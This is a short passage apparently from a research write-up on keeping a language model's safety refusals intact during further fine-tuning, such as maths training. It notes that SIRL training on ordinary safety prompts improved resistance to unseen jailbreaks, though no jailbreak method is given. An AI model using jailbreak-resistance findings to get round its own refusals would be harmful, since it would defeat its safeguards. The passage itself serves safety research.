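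Either version protects refusals only on requests similar to those in the set. SIRL gives some reason to expect wider benefits, since training on ordinary safety prompts improved resistance to jailbreaks that were not in the training data. No one has yet measured how well refusals would survive maths training under such a penalty, or how much maths performance would be lost.
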